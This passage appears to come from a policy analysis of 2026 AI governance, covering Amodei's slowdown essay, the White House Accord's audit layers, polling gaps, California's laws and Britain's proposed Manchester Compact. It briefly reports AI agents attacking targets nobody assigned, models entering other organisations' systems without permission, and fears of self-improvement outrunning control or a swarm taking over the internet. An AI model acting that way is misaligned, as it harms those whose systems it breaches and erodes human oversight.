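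Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, in an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to stop training them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports his two reasons. The first was that AI models increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

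He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and finally governments would seek a global agreement, possibly with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

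Amodei changed his mind more because of the technology than because of public opinion. In 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense because the models were too weak to do much damage on their own (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). In Gallup's surveys, Americans were about as negative about AI in 2023 as in 2026, so worsening opinion can't explain the change. Public attention can explain some of the timing, because Coxon's warning had just reached millions of people and a company that stayed silent would have looked worse.

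David Sacks, a Trump adviser on technology, saw commercial motives behind the calls for a slowdown. He wrote that companies "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He had also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. Fear of liability is a plausible motive, and it would be a good reason to slow down. A joint slowdown would also suit the leading companies commercially, since none of them would lose ground to another. But technology shares fell on the Monday after the essay, according to The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026), and Anthropic was preparing to sell its own shares to the public, so it is hard to see the essay as a sales pitch.

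Competition law was an obstacle to a joint slowdown. It was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let rivals agree on a pace, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

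A few people can sue whatever the majority thinks, so the suit doesn't show that customers want faster AI. Even if it fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with each other. Each company can still slow down alone, as Sacks pointed out, but that means letting its rivals overtake it, which is the problem Amodei wanted coordination to solve.

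### From "hoax" to the White House Accord

Trump rejected the warnings within two days. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called the warnings a hoax and spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China. An election was seven weeks away, and most voters disagreed with both men.

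On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is now his administration's term for all AI.) The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- controls that monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
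- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who makes an independent assessment
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The Accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). For now, Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

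The Accord's terms suited the companies. Its external auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to take, but it drops the most useful part of that step, the reporting of incidents by evaluators. The Accord's auditors report to the company's own board. The Accord also omits his other two steps, so it doesn't address the pace of AI development. OpenAI had asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements, but the Accord it signed three weeks later contains none.

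It is less clear why Trump wanted an agreement two weeks after dismissing the danger. Basu links it to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Public opinion probably contributed. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the poll taken that week, and a signing ceremony with famous executives would be an easy way to look active. But Johnson had already said in mid-September that he expected such a meeting, so the plan did not depend on that poll.

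In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that policy had "apparently" reversed direction, from a June order under which the government examines models to a September agreement under which companies examine themselves. The June reviews continued, but the new commitments were weaker even though far more voters were now paying attention.

In December the administration gave the companies until 31 December to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor but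 won't necessarily learn what the auditor found, so they will have little evidence for deciding whether the company deserves their trust.

Binding rules might come from a government task force that Trump announced on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to deliver its report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. The charter also covers the consequences of excessive regulation.

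### What people asked for and what they got

| What Americans told pollsters in September and October 2026 | What the federal government had adopted by early December |
|---|---|
| 64% say AI is developing too fast | No limit on the pace of development |
| About eight in ten want the government to make human control a high priority | Companies promise to monitor their own models |
| Most want federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards | Companies write their own minimum standards |
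| 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems | Classified tests and early government access, under an unpublished framework |
| Most want to develop AI faster than China | The president's main reason for refusing a slowdown |

The government came closest to public wishes on hacking and on China, two subjects that security officials would have cared about without any polls.

One reason for the gap is that the president can restrict exports on security grounds within hours but probably needs Congress to make companies train their models more slowly. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated a safety bill in September, largely because of Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse's account of Semafor's reporting. Cruz had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, so his involvement is some evidence that an alarmed public can move legislators. But the House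 was in recess until November. Although Democrats have since won both chambers, Trump can still veto their bills.

People also have no direct way to refuse a new model. Residents of Sunbury could vote on a data centre because the company needed land and water from their city. Anthropic and OpenAI don't need that permission to train a model, and most customers don't want to give up their chatbots. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents said neither party could do a good job of handling AI.

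The public wants AI to slow down and the United States to beat China, which lets politicians such as Trump pursue the second goal while ignoring the first. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* attributes his refusal mainly to competition with China. He may sincerely believe in that competition, but polls that force a choice between the two goals suggest that most voters would accept some risk of losing the lead. No pollster told respondents how long a slowdown would last or what it would cost, so support might shrink if a bill specified both.

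By mid-September, California's governor had signed two laws on checking AI, LaCasse reports. Under one, the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors, due by 2029. These laws come closer than the Accord to what people told pollsters they wanted, because the state decides who may do the checking. But they don't slow development either, and neither includes a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model, as the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 did.

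### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, according to a statement from his office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

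Burnham's warning about self-improving AI repeats Amodei's first concern from September, so insiders probably influenced the proposal at least as much as voters did. The proposal still fits British opinion, since Britons had the strongest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment.

Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most to the compact, were the least keen on international rules, but they were only mildly reluctant. An American president would be unlikely to lose many votes by signing the compact, and China's government does not depend on winning elections.

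Governments are a bigger obstacle than voters. Trump sees AI as a race that one country will win, and the checks in his Accord are voluntary. He might accept a compact limited to voluntary checks, since the Accord already covers internal oversight and outside auditors. Amodei's speed limit would be much harder to agree on, because each side would have to trust the other not to cheat or be able to inspect its data centres.

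Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British AI law that a parliamentary committee asked for in September. Britain could pass its own law without American or Chinese consent, and it would bind any company that sells AI there. If the law has to wait for the compact, British voters may get neither for some time.
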